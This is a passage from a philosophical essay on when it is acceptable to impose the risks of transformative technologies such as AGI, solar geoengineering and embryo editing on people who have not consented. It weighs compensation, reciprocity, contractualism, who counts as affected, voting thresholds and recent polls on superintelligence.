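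Häggström describes a taxi approaching a canal bridge that has begun to lift. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives. The driver asks whether he should jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You say no. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman of OpenAI, which was then about to release GPT-5. He admits that the model could do far more good than saving five minutes, and that nobody had a reliable estimate of the danger. But far more people were at risk, and the driver, unlike Altman, asked the people he would endanger.

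If the driver jumps and lands safely, he has still done something wrong. Hansson makes a similar point about someone who throws a brick off a tall building without checking whether anyone is below. We can't judge such acts only by what happens afterwards. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and thought ignition very unlikely, but they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". The people who ordered the test went ahead without knowing, as we do now, that the atmosphere could not ignite.

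### How much risk is acceptable

No one can live without endangering others a little. Häggström notes that whenever he crosses a street, he runs a tiny risk of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, as a wrong turn in Sarajevo did in 1914. He wouldn't object to a new AI model if its chance of ending civilisation were 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>, so the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk must be somewhere above that.

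One in a million sounds safe, but when the danger is to all eight billion people alive, it works out at

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 expected deaths.

Häggström remarks that this is a lot of corpses for a single product, but he doesn't treat the calculation as proof that such a risk is always wrong. It multiplies a very small probability by a very large loss, and decision theorists still disagree about when that is reasonable. Pascal reasoned in a similar way when he argued that even a slim chance of heaven was worth any sacrifice. If the loss includes the 10<sup>16</sup> people whom the philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks could live on Earth in the future, the same one-in-a-million risk means an expected loss of ten billion lives. Häggström now considers counting future people an unhelpful detour, because people already have enough reason to object when their own lives are at stake.

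A product certain to kill 8,000 people has the same expected death toll as one with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, so comparing expected deaths can't settle which is worse. Many people would consider the second much worse because nobody would be left to recover, while others would prefer it because it would almost certainly kill no one.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept a much higher risk. His "Faust parameter", the largest chance of extinction he would tolerate for the sake of advanced AI, is 2%. He reasons that AI might save humanity from the many other dangers it faces. Häggström won't name his own limit but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double digits. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

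Even someone who agrees with Aaronson should not apply his figure to each new model. If every release carried a separate 2% risk of catastrophe, the total risk would reach 50.7% by the 35th release (1 − 0.98<sup>35</sup>). Several companies release models, so 35 is not many. To keep the total risk of 35 releases at 2%, each would have to carry a risk of no more than about 1 in 1,700.

The calculation assumes that the risks are independent, which may not be true. If the 2% mostly reflects doubt about whether AI of this kind is dangerous at all, each safe release is some evidence that it isn't, and the total risk grows more slowly. But later models are more capable, so the risk per release could rise. In either case, the total matters to the people at risk, and a company that asks only whether its next model is safe enough never has to justify that total.

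Aaronson treats the acceptable level of risk as a matter of individual judgement, which brings back the problem of consent. He can accept a 2% chance of death for himself, but an AI that posed that risk would also pose it to people who would accept only a one-in-a-million chance.

### Paying for the risk

Since a veto would forbid too much, philosophers have looked for other ways to justify imposing a risk on someone who hasn't agreed to it. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick saw that this is hard for anyone who believes in strong individual rights, because if stealing a penny violates someone's rights, it would be arbitrary to say that imposing a small enough chance of death does not. He suggested that people may sometimes do risky things provided they compensate those they harm. By his definition, full compensation leaves the victim no worse off than if the action had never happened.

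Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, shows that the timing of the payment matters. He imagines ten million people who live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury from falling aircraft parts, so about ten will be hit. One is Jeb, an Amish farmer, who loses an arm. The airlines could pay each victim $500,000, or they could give everyone 50 cents in advance and nothing more. Both schemes cost about $5 million and are worth the same to each person beforehand. But it would be callous to tell Jeb after his injury that the 50 cents had already compensated him.

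Compensation could help with solar geoengineering. Countries that wanted cooling could set up a fund for farmers who lost rainfall, although it would be hard to prove which droughts the cooling had caused. Compensation can't justify a risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it. A company could only pay in advance, which Endörfer finds callous.

Nozick also noticed that people may fear an injury even when they know they would be fully compensated. A rule that let anyone impose a danger as long as they paid would let them decide what other people's safety was worth.

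### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk by other people, but he thinks this right has to give way fairly often for social life to be possible. Reciprocity is part of his account of when it should give way. You and I endanger each other by driving, but we are both better off than if neither of us could drive. People who don't drive may gain from other risky activities. On this view, a risk can be acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person who bears it.

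This explains why people can buy a car without asking everyone's permission, and why Jeb, who gets nothing from aviation, has a stronger complaint than a frequent flyer. It also gives a group something definite to show, namely what the people it endangers get in return.

AI companies' founders and investors stand to become extraordinarily rich and powerful, while a subsistence farmer gets a promise that benefits will reach her eventually. She also imposes no comparable risk on them. The companies would say that they offer a great deal, including cures and cheaper goods, and might add that their own staff would die in a catastrophe too, but sharing a danger doesn't make the exchange of risk for benefits fair. Solar geoengineering could be worse in this respect for a poor country that has burned little fossil fuel, since the country might suffer first from other countries' emissions and then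 from their remedy.

Hansson's test is therefore demanding, though a transformative technology could pass it. If the countries most at risk from heat helped to design a cooling programme and shared in its benefits, they would have much less reason to object. But the test doesn't specify how large a danger a fair exchange can include, and people can hardly trade risks of extinction with one another.

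### Justifying the risk to each person

A third approach comes from contractualism, a moral theory that T. M. Scanlon developed. According to Scanlon, an action is right if it follows a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare one person's complaint with another's and don't add them up, so they would save one person from death rather than cure any number of headaches.

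The philosopher Johann Frick extends this to risk by asking whether we could justify an action to each person beforehand. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) explains the theory through Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children. One vaccine would save them all but paralyse one of each child's legs. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 would die.

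Suppose full health is worth 10 to Ann, one of the children, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The safe vaccine gives her 8 for certain. The risky one has an expected value of 0.999 × 10 = 9.99, so someone who cared only about Ann would choose it. The same is true of every other child, and whoever chose the risky vaccine could tell each of them, including those who later died, that it had been the best choice for them at the time.

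Rüger finds this seductive but rejects it. In his counterexample, a villain holds 26 hostages in boxes and makes you choose between letting him kill the one in the weakest box and letting him disfigure the other 25, which would lower their wellbeing from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that a woman named Zeta is in the weakest box, contractualists say you must save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weakest one. Each hostage's expected wellbeing is then about 9.62 if you allow the killing and 9.52 if you allow the disfigurement, so under Frick's theory you should let the villain kill. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should make that right.

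One approach is to consider the complaints people would have after the expected harm has happened. But then someone harmed by air travel could forbid it altogether. Endörfer thinks the theory can avoid this result if victims receive enough compensation. Suikkanen takes a middle position and counts both the harm people suffer and the risks they have to live under.

Frick's theory especially appeals to a group that can't ask everyone, because it can justify a decision to each person without needing their answer. It works best when everyone is already in danger and the same gamble improves everyone's chances. Solar geoengineering might come close if a runaway rise in temperature threatened every country. AGI fits less well because people's prospects differ. Suppose that building it now carried a 2% risk of killing everyone but would cut one cancer patient's chance of dying from 50% to 25%. The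 patient should want it built, but a healthy twenty-year-old would be taking the same 2% risk for very little benefit and might do better to wait for a safer version.

A contractualist would then have to compare their complaints. The patient stands to lose 25 percentage points in her chance of survival if the company waits, and the twenty-year-old stands to lose 2 if it doesn't, so the patient's complaint is stronger. Since contractualism doesn't add complaints together, hers would still be stronger if she were the only patient and eight billion people were in the twenty-year-old's position. Taken strictly, the theory would let a company accept 160 million expected deaths to improve one person's chances. That is a good reason to think that the number of people affected must matter somewhere in the ethics of risk, whatever we owe to each person separately.

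### Agreement without a veto

None of these theories gives each person a veto, but refusal still matters. If people have even a defeasible right not to be put at risk, a group needs a good reason to override it and must give that reason to the people concerned. Häggström therefore thinks AI developers must show convincingly that the danger is small before they release a model, without the public having to prove that it is large.

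A group also has less excuse for going ahead if it could get similar benefits at lower risk. The airlines can't justify falling debris to Jeb if they skipped inspections. Likewise, an AI company that says it must accept some danger to cure diseases should explain why a slower or narrower project wouldn't cure them. Asking people early helps because they can propose alternatives while the plan is still easy to change.

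When a smaller community would bear a special burden, its agreement can matter more. The philosopher Kyle Whyte, whom Wong cites, argues that if early geoengineering research risks giving others great control over Indigenous peoples' basic needs, it should be tied to a consent process that follows those peoples' own laws. Each people would decide as a group rather than member by member, but could still have the power to refuse.

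Häggström asks for democratic consent from the world as a whole, having given up on informed consent in the medical sense. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central campaign issue and voters understand it well, and in 2025 he saw neither condition met. Daily Maverick columnist Steven Boykey Sidley also wants a vote, but admits he has no idea what the question on the ballot would be. Even a well-run American election on a clear question would leave out most of the people exposed to the risk.

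## Whose approval counts and how much is enough

Americans make up about 4% of the world's population. If 70% of them voted to build AGI, supporters would call it a landslide, and critics could reply that less than 3% of humanity had agreed. Both would be correct about the numbers, but they disagree about the denominator, the people whose approval counts. A group can't show that it has enough support until it can say who those people are.

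### Who belongs in the count

The broadest answer is the all-affected principle, that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. In *The All Affected Interests Principle*, Warren (2017) thinks this expresses a very basic intuition about what democracy is good for. People with no say in decisions that significantly affect their lives are at the mercy of forces they can hardly control.

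A rival principle gives a say only to the people a decision binds. On this view, Americans vote on American taxes because they have to pay them, and Canadians get no vote even if those taxes hurt Canadian businesses. This is closer to how elections work, and it avoids some odd results, such as giving suitors a vote on whom a woman marries. Robert Nozick imagined a woman with four suitors, all deeply affected by her choice, but nobody thinks they should get to vote on it.

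The two principles differ on solar geoengineering. If the United States licensed a company to dim the sun, the licence would bind only people under American law, so the principle that counts only people subject to a decision would give no say to a farmer in Bangladesh whose monsoon shifted. Read strictly, that principle would give nobody a say over a company's release of AGI, because the company would not be passing a law and so would bind nobody. Its defenders could avoid this by counting anyone who can't escape a power as subject to it. But a transformative technology is hard to escape by definition, so both principles would then include almost the same people.

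The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in a 2007 article that anyone who takes the all-affected principle seriously has to include nearly everyone in nearly every decision. Suppose a country plans to vote on dimming the sun and wants to invite everyone the decision will affect. A yes would affect the whole world, while a no may affect far fewer people. The country can't tell whom to invite until it knows the result, and the result depends on whom it invites. Goodin's solution is to include everyone who might be affected by any possible outcome. Because someone also has to choose what goes on the ballot, he counts the possible outcomes of every option that could have been on it, which leaves out hardly anyone.

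*Democratically Binding* (Goodin, 2011) accepts this conclusion, at least for an ideal world, which would not need to limit who gets the vote but should still limit what they can vote about. Such limits would protect the woman from her suitors.

Critics object that a principle putting everyone in every electorate is useless for drawing boundaries, which was its intended purpose. This is a good objection for local decisions, such as parking rules in Lyon, but a much weaker one for AGI or solar geoengineering, which really would affect most of the world. Heritable genome editing falls somewhere in between, because one edited child makes almost no difference to people in other countries, but a million edited children might affect them.

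People can have a say in a decision without having a vote on it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) describes the principle as affected people's claim to be able to influence the decision. Nobody knows how to hold a global referendum, but governments could give vulnerable countries seats on the body that supervises a cooling programme. However, "influence" can mean very little, and a company might think it had satisfied the principle by reading the letters people sent it.

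### Why no vote can settle who may vote

A vote cannot settle whose approval counts, because somebody must first decide who can take part in it. For example, a vote on whether poor countries should have a say in geoengineering would already exclude them if only rich countries took part, and would already include them if every country did. Holding an earlier vote to choose the voters would raise the same problem.

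Wars, treaties and inheritance set the boundaries of real electorates, and their members voted on other things afterwards. The rival principle doesn't remove the difficulty, because laws have to exist before anyone can be bound by them. It also fits existing electorates less neatly than it seems to. Knowledge Should Be Free (2021) summarises Goodin's point that a country's laws can bind foreigners abroad who have no part in making them.

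Choosing whose approval counts therefore requires an argument about what votes are for. People who value votes as protection against harm will want to include everyone who could be harmed. Those who see voting as a way for a community to govern itself may prefer a single country whose citizens already share institutions. Intentionally or not, a company that consults its users, or a thousand Americans, has taken a side in this argument.

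For a technology that nobody can avoid, protecting people seems the better reason to require their approval, which makes it natural to measure approval as a share of everyone alive. National votes could still matter as parts of a larger decision, but none of them could authorise the technology for the rest of the world.

### Majority, supermajority and unanimity

Once we know who counts, a simple majority is the obvious threshold to try. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that when there are two options, majority rule is the only voting rule that meets four conditions:

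- It always gives a result, even if the result is a tie.
- It ignores who cast which vote (anonymity).
- If every voter switched sides, the result would switch too, so neither option starts with an advantage (neutrality).
- If the options are tied and one voter moves toward one of them, that option wins (positive responsiveness).

A two-thirds rule breaks neutrality. In a village of 100, a proposal needs 67 votes to pass, while 34 are enough to keep things as they are. This is unfair if the two options deserve equal treatment, but perhaps they don't when voters can reverse only one of them. A country that rejects AGI this year can approve it next year. If it approves AGI by 51% to 49% and a few people later change their minds, the new majority may be stuck with the result. This is probably the best argument for a supermajority, although waiting also does irreversible harm, for instance to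 patients who die before a cure arrives.

Unanimity is the only threshold that guarantees you will never be overruled, but it easily leads to stalemate, as the last section described. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock treated the choice of threshold as a trade-off. Let k be the share of people who must agree. The expected harm from being overruled, E(k), falls as k rises and reaches zero at unanimity. The burden of deciding, D(k), rises with k, because proposers have to persuade more people and the last few can hold out for a better deal. The best threshold minimizes E(k) + D(k).

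Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 51% rule places a burden on people of 60 from being overruled and 10 from the effort of deciding. For a two-thirds rule the figures are 35 and 20, and for a 90% rule they are 10 and 70. The totals are 70, 55 and 80, so two-thirds is best. If a different decision would do three times as much harm to whoever lost, the totals become 190, 125 and 100, and 90% is best. On this account 51% has no special status, and a society could sensibly settle its parking rules by a bare majority while requiring a much larger one for AGI.

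Buchanan and Tullock's model is less neutral than it looks, because people can also suffer from inaction. High thresholds favour the status quo, however bad it is and whoever created it. If a factory is already polluting a town, for example, a unanimity rule lets its owner veto limits on the pollution. The political scientist Douglas Rae and others made this objection.

A two-thirds rule favors the status quo, which for AGI can be described in two ways. If the status quo is a world without AGI, companies need the support of two-thirds of the public before they go ahead. If it is a world in which companies are already building AGI, opponents need two-thirds to stop them. A supermajority rule for approving a technology therefore protects the public only if companies have to wait for the vote before going ahead.

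For an irreversible technology that nobody can avoid, requiring more than a bare majority seems reasonable, but requiring near-unanimity would give a few objectors too much power. The argument doesn't yield an exact figure because the right threshold depends on how bad the worst outcomes are and how much people would lose by waiting, and supporters and opponents disagree about both.

### Enough support to win

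A movement can succeed with far less support than this. Activists often cite the "3.5% rule", which comes from data that the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan collected on campaigns around the world. In those data, nonviolent campaigns succeeded once more than 3.5% of the population took a sustained, active part. Politics Outdoors' *The 3.5% fallacy* (2025) estimates that this would be about 11 million protesters in the United States, and objects that the rule skips larger questions, such as when so many people could protest peacefully at all. The figure also comes from "maximalist" campaigns, which try to replace a regime, so it may not apply even to an ordinary protest against a government policy, let alone to a group that wants to build something.

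Chenoweth has become more cautious about the rule, and in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2024) describes it as a tendency rather than a law. Bahrain's uprising of 2011–2014 failed although more than 6% of the population took part at its peak. Most successful nonviolent mass movements never reached 3.5%, and staying power probably matters as much as size. Chenoweth also thinks, in a passage that Commons Library quotes, that the people in the streets are usually only a small part of a movement's support, though nobody can tell how large that support is without thorough polling.

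Another popular number is 25%, from an experiment by Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They put 194 people recruited online into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on a single name. The researchers then introduced confederates who always used a different name, to see how many it would take to make the group switch.

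The five groups with minorities below 25% all kept the old name, and on average only 6% of their ordinary members were using the new one at the end. In the other five groups, the minorities were between 25% and 31%, and the new name won a majority each time. Minorities of 25–27% brought over between 72% and 100% of the others. The largest minority to fail was 21%, and in one pair of groups a single extra confederate was enough to turn failure into success.

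Centola and colleagues say that 25% is not a universal value. In their model, the tipping point is lower when people have short memories, and earlier estimates by other researchers ranged from 10% to 40%. The participants also had no attachment to the name they started with and were penalized whenever they failed to match. Someone who thinks AGI might kill her children is unlikely to change her mind because a quarter of her acquaintances have.

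Even if both numbers were exact, a group could learn from them how to win but not whether it was entitled to. The confederates in the experiment worked for the researchers and had no right to choose the name, and adding one more could hardly have given them that right. Centola and colleagues mention that organisations and governments might plant people online to shift opinion, as the Chinese government reportedly does with paid commentators. If passing a tipping point conferred a right to decide, a government could get that right by paying enough commentators.

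The 3.5% rule has the same problem, since two opposed movements could each mobilize 3.5% of a country's population. A company might not even need that much public participation, since it can build AGI with investors, engineers and electricity.

### "Broad societal consensus"

Some people who work on transformative technologies have published their own standards for how much approval they need. The best known comes from a summit on human gene editing that American, British and Chinese academies held in Washington in December 2015. Its organising committee wrote in the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015) that it would be irresponsible to use heritable editing in patients until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application".

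It was remarkable for a committee made up mostly of scientists to promise that safety alone would not be enough. The committee also required consensus on each proposed application, so the public might accept edits that prevent a fatal disease and still reject edits that make children taller. But it didn't say whose consensus it meant, how anyone would measure it or who would announce that it had been reached. It described the human genome as shared among all nations, which suggests a worldwide consensus, but it also said that each nation has the authority to regulate activities within its territory.

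The next summit took place in Hong Kong in 2018, just as news broke of He Jiankui's edited twins. The organisers condemned his experiment as irresponsible. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) also lists what would make heritable editing acceptable one day: independent oversight, a compelling medical need, no reasonable alternative, long-term follow-up and attention to the effects on society. The organisers no longer asked for consensus. They expected public acceptability to vary between jurisdictions, and thought it was time to define a pathway toward clinical trials. Five of them had also signed the 2015 statement. The 2018 summary of that statement repeats that clinical use would be irresponsible but omits the condition of societal consensus.

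A third committee called heritable editing "unacceptable at this time" in the Royal Society's *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (2023). It observed that societal discussion and policy debate had not concluded, but again did not include consensus among its minimum conditions, which were safety and efficacy, legal authorisation and rigorous oversight.

Dropping the requirement for consensus can fairly be defended. A worldwide consensus on altering embryos may never exist, and a condition that nobody can meet is in effect a ban. People can check whether legal approval has been given, and in a democracy the legislators who grant it have to face voters. But each country grants legal permission separately, and the 2015 committee had warned that edits would not stay within one country. Replacing consensus with law changes both how much approval is needed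 and whose approval counts.

Some scientists and campaigners still hold to the older standard. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* calls for a moratorium until society reaches a consensus. In the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025), three bodies representing gene and cell therapy developers asked for a ten-year global pause. It is much easier to check whether ten years have passed than whether society has reached a consensus, but the public may be just as divided when the pause ends.

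### "Strong public buy-in"

AI has a similar standard, though the people who proposed it mostly wanted to stop the technology. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risks, organised the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Its signatories include Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and five Nobel laureates. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, lifting the prohibition would require "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably.

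"Strong" presumably means more than 51%, but the statement specifies no figure, electorate or procedure. The institute commissioned a poll that suggests one way to measure buy-in. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm questioned 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It first defined superhuman AI for them as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. It counted people as "bought in" if they wanted such AI developed through normal business processes or as fast as possible. By that measure, 16% were bought in, 16% were ambiguous and 64% were not bought in.

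That 64% includes the 30% of all respondents who thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI and about 34% who would allow it once someone had confirmed that people could control it and make it safe. If scientists reached the consensus that the statement requires, that would meet the second group's condition. Together with the 16% already bought in, this group would make up 50% of respondents, not counting anyone in the ambiguous group. Public buy-in might therefore follow scientific consensus fairly quickly, or the 30% who reject development outright might be too many for anyone to call that buy-in strong.

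The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) presents its poll results as a "clear mandate" to advance cautiously. A poll can't provide a mandate for either caution or speed. A stronger argument for the institute's position is that a group needs much less authorisation to ask for a delay than to impose something permanent.

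### What the newest polls found

Polls are still the best evidence of where people stand, and pollsters ran many in the United States in the autumn of 2026. At the end of September, Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered American voters about companies building superintelligent AI, and 58% were opposed. The pollster told them that such AI would outdo people at almost any task, from doing science to planning strategy and persuading others (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). In the same survey, 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

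Other pollsters asked about policies. Earlier that month Data for Progress described a bill in Congress to more than 1,300 likely voters. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a regulator had set rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed. Between 13 and 15 September Public First, polling for Politico, asked 2,064 adults whether AI development should pause or continue. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 48% wanted a pause, 31% wanted to continue and 22% didn't know.

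Two polls in the same month found 68% and 48% support for something like a pause. Part of the gap could be because one poll asked likely voters and the other asked all adults. But the Data for Progress question was about a specific bill that also banned superintelligence, and only about 7% of respondents gave no answer, a third of Politico's figure. People who have no view seem to give one when a pollster offers them something specific to agree with.

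The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) provides the clearest evidence on wording. On 10 and 11 June the institute, a think tank, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. One policy was a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, to last until research proved them safe. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, support for the ban among the same voters fell by two-thirds, to 21%, and 66% chose the standards.

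May's theorem covers only two options, and these results show why that limitation matters. Standards also beat no regulation, by 78% to 8%, so they beat each alternative in a direct comparison. A referendum that offered only a ban or no rules would have produced a convincing majority for a policy that most voters didn't prefer. Whoever chooses the options on a ballot therefore has considerable power over which policy wins a majority.

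A poll's wording can also sway people. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) criticises a survey by Blue Rose Research that talked about an economy "already rigged for the elite" before measuring opinions. ITIF, a think tank that favours rapid innovation, has an interest in finding fault, but that phrase would be hard to defend in any poll. But adding arguments to a question doesn't always change the answers much. In 2023 YouGov tested three versions of a question about a six-month pause on some AI development. Support was 58% when the question gave no arguments, 61% when it gave arguments for a pause and 60% when it gave arguments on both sides. Changing the alternatives people are offered seems to matter more than adding arguments.

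Some findings hold despite these differences. Few Americans share the fastest-moving companies' wish to build superhuman AI as quickly as possible. In the 2025 poll, 5% thought developers should do so. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they could demonstrate control over it. Opponents also feel more strongly than supporters. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an autumn poll for ABC News and The Washington Post in which 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good.

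Yet AI is not what most people think about when they vote. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters who agreed across party lines that the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide AI's future. The same voters ranked AI last in a list of 13 issues. A new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against, commissioned the poll.

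Suppose the 58% who oppose superintelligence in Bryson Gillette's newest poll voted the same way in a referendum that required a two-thirds majority. A proposal to let the companies proceed would fail badly, but a proposal to stop them would also fail, and they would continue against the wishes of a majority.

### An example with ten million people

Imagine a country of 10 million people where a group of 2,000 activists wants to introduce a transformative technology that would affect everyone in the country and nobody outside it. Twenty percent of the population approve, 45% disapprove and 35% have no view. Each supporter would gain 10 units and each opponent would lose 1. Assume for now that people with no view would neither gain nor lose.

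| Standard | What it requires | What the project has | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of people with a view | More than 3.25 million | 2 million (31%) | Fails |
| Majority of everyone | More than 5 million | 2 million (20%) | Fails |
| Two-thirds of everyone | About 6.67 million | 2 million (20%) | Fails |
| Unanimity | No objections | 4.5 million objections | Fails |
| Votes weighted by what is at stake | More than half the weight | 20 million against 4.5 million (82%) | Passes |
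| Gains minus losses | More than zero | +15.5 million | Passes |
| The 3.5% rule | 350,000 active participants | 2,000 (0.02%) | Falls short |
| The 25% tipping point | 2.5 million committed people | 2 million at most | Falls short |
| "Broad societal consensus" | Undefined | 20% for, 45% against | Fails on any reading |
| "Strong public buy-in" | Undefined | 20% for, 45% against | Fails on any reading |

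Opponents can truthfully say that 80% of people haven't approved the project, or that 69% of people with an opinion are against it, but not that most people reject it, since only 45% do. Under a two-thirds rule, they could ban the technology if the rule counted only people with an opinion, but not if it also counted the 35% with no view.

The activists might hope to win these people over. To get a majority of everyone without converting any opponents, they would need just over 3 million of the 3.5 million, or about 86%. They could not get a two-thirds majority this way, because winning over all 3.5 million would bring support to only 55%.

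These figures alone can't settle the trade-off between the risk of being overruled and the effort of deciding, because they don't measure how hard it is to reach agreement. But Buchanan and Tullock would point out that the activists could offer a deal. If each supporter gave up 2.25 of her 10, the supporters could fully compensate all 4.5 million opponents and still keep 7.75 each. An opponent who was worried only about her own loss would then have no reason to vote no, and even unanimity might be possible. Making such an offer to 4.5 million people would be expensive, and some would refuse because their objection was never about compensation. If the activists go ahead without paying anyone, the opponents still bear their losses, even though they could have been compensated.

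The project passes only when the rule counts stakes. If people deserve a say because a decision affects them, it is natural to think that those it affects more should have more say. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby examine several ways of doing this. One weights each person's vote in proportion to how much the decision affects her interests, which gives the supporters in this example 82% of the total. Another, which Goodin and Ana Tanasoca proposed, gives everyone the same total voting power and lets them choose how to spread it over many decisions. A supporter could then put ten times as much into this vote as an opponent did, but she would have less left for votes on taxes and schools.

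The great advantage of Goodin and Tanasoca's proposal is that nobody has to measure the stakes from outside. Proportional weighting needs someone to establish that supporters really gain ten times as much as opponents lose. That figure would probably come from the activists, and the 4.5 million people who disapprove may do so because they don't believe it. The result also depends on that figure. If supporters gained only twice what opponents lost, the weighted vote would go against the project by 4.5 million to 4 million.

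The assumption about people with no view is no safer. A technology can harm people who have no opinion about it, and many of them may not have heard of it yet. If each of them lost 5, their losses would total 17.5 million, more than the 15.5 million surplus that had seemed to justify the project.

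## Disapproval as a claim on the project

The 4.5 million opponents in the example each count as one objection, but they may object to different things. One expects to lose her farm, another thinks the technology is sinful, and a third likes it but resents not being asked. No single answer would satisfy all of them, and perhaps not all of them should be able to stop the project.

An objection can also rest on a mistake. Suppose a farmer opposes solar geoengineering because she wrongly thinks it will stop her rain. The group will never have to compensate her for that drought, but it should still show her its evidence, listen to her reply before it goes ahead, and promise to pay if the rain does fail. If the group trusts its own forecasts, it should expect that promise to cost little. It can't disregard critics just because it believes they are mistaken, since a group about to make a terrible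 error will believe the same about its critics.

### What would answer an objection

Most objections to a transformative technology rest on one or more of six grounds, and an answer to one may not address another.

| Ground | Example | What could answer it | What would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to oneself | A farmer expects her rain to fail | Evidence of safety, or full compensation | A promise that the world as a whole will gain |
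| Harm to others | A doctor fears that edited children will fall ill | Protection for the children | Paying the doctor |
| Loss of a valued way of life | A translator loves a craft that AGI would make unnecessary | An exemption that keeps the craft alive | Replacing her wages |
| Religious or moral rejection | A believer thinks God sets the length of a life | Freedom to take no part | Proof that the treatment is safe |
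| Unfair distribution of gains | A worker expects investors to keep the profits | A share | Proof that the profits will be huge |
| Not having been asked | A citizen likes the technology but not how it arrived | A vote while the answer can still change something | The benefits themselves |

An AI company accused of ignoring the public may respond with safety tests, which are useful but address a different complaint. This mistake is easier to make when one person objects on several grounds. In *Indigeneity in Geoengineering Discourses*, Kyle Whyte quotes Ben Powless, a Mohawk who represented the Indigenous Environmental Network. Powless said that for too long others had used his peoples' bodies and lands to test new technologies, that geoengineering would put Mother Earth at risk, and that simple and just solutions were already available. A study showing that the particles used in geoengineering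 are harmless would address only part of the second objection.

Exemptions are the hardest remedy to offer people who object to a transformative technology. A believer can decline a treatment that extends life, but her children will still grow up among people who live to 200. A translator can keep translating for pleasure, but she also valued that other people needed her work. A group could help her more by slowing down than by paying her, because people in her position would have time to build a different life.

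People can object to not being asked even when everything turns out well. Philosophers in the republican tradition, which defines freedom as not living at someone else's mercy, think it is wrong to hold unaccountable power over people even if you use it kindly. On this view, sharing the profits generously doesn't answer the objection, because the recipients still had no control over what happened to them. The best remedy is to give people a say early on. In *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*, Talati (2025) argues that communities around the world deserve inclusive and accountable oversight of research, long before anyone is ready to cool the planet.

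Some people would accept none of these remedies. If someone believes that humans have no business altering the sky, no payment or safeguard will change her mind, and she can't avoid living under the altered sky. Philosophers have proposed several tests for deciding whether her objection should count against the project at all.

### Reasonable disagreement

Counting every unanswered objection would give everyone a veto again, while counting only correct ones would let a group that was right ignore everybody else. Public reason appears to fall between consent and truth, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*. Roughly, it requires people who hold power to be able to justify it in terms that others could accept despite having different religions and values.

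John Rawls developed the best-known version. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, he calls reasonable pluralism, the fact that reasonable people hold conflicting religious and philosophical views, a basic feature of democracy. *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political* explains that he sees this disagreement as the normal result of people using their reason under free institutions, not as a sign that some of them are stupid or dishonest, and that he expects it to last. But political power is always coercive, so it needs a justification that doesn't depend on any one of these views. *Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2008) quotes Rawls's principle of legitimacy, which requires political power to follow a constitution whose essentials all citizens "may reasonably be expected to endorse".

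Rawls wrote this principle for constitutions, and Song notes in *Rawls's Liberal Principle of Legitimacy* that Rawls says little to develop or explain it. Like Estlund's question about bosses, the principle concerns governments, but it seems fair to extend it to a company whose technology is as unavoidable as the law.

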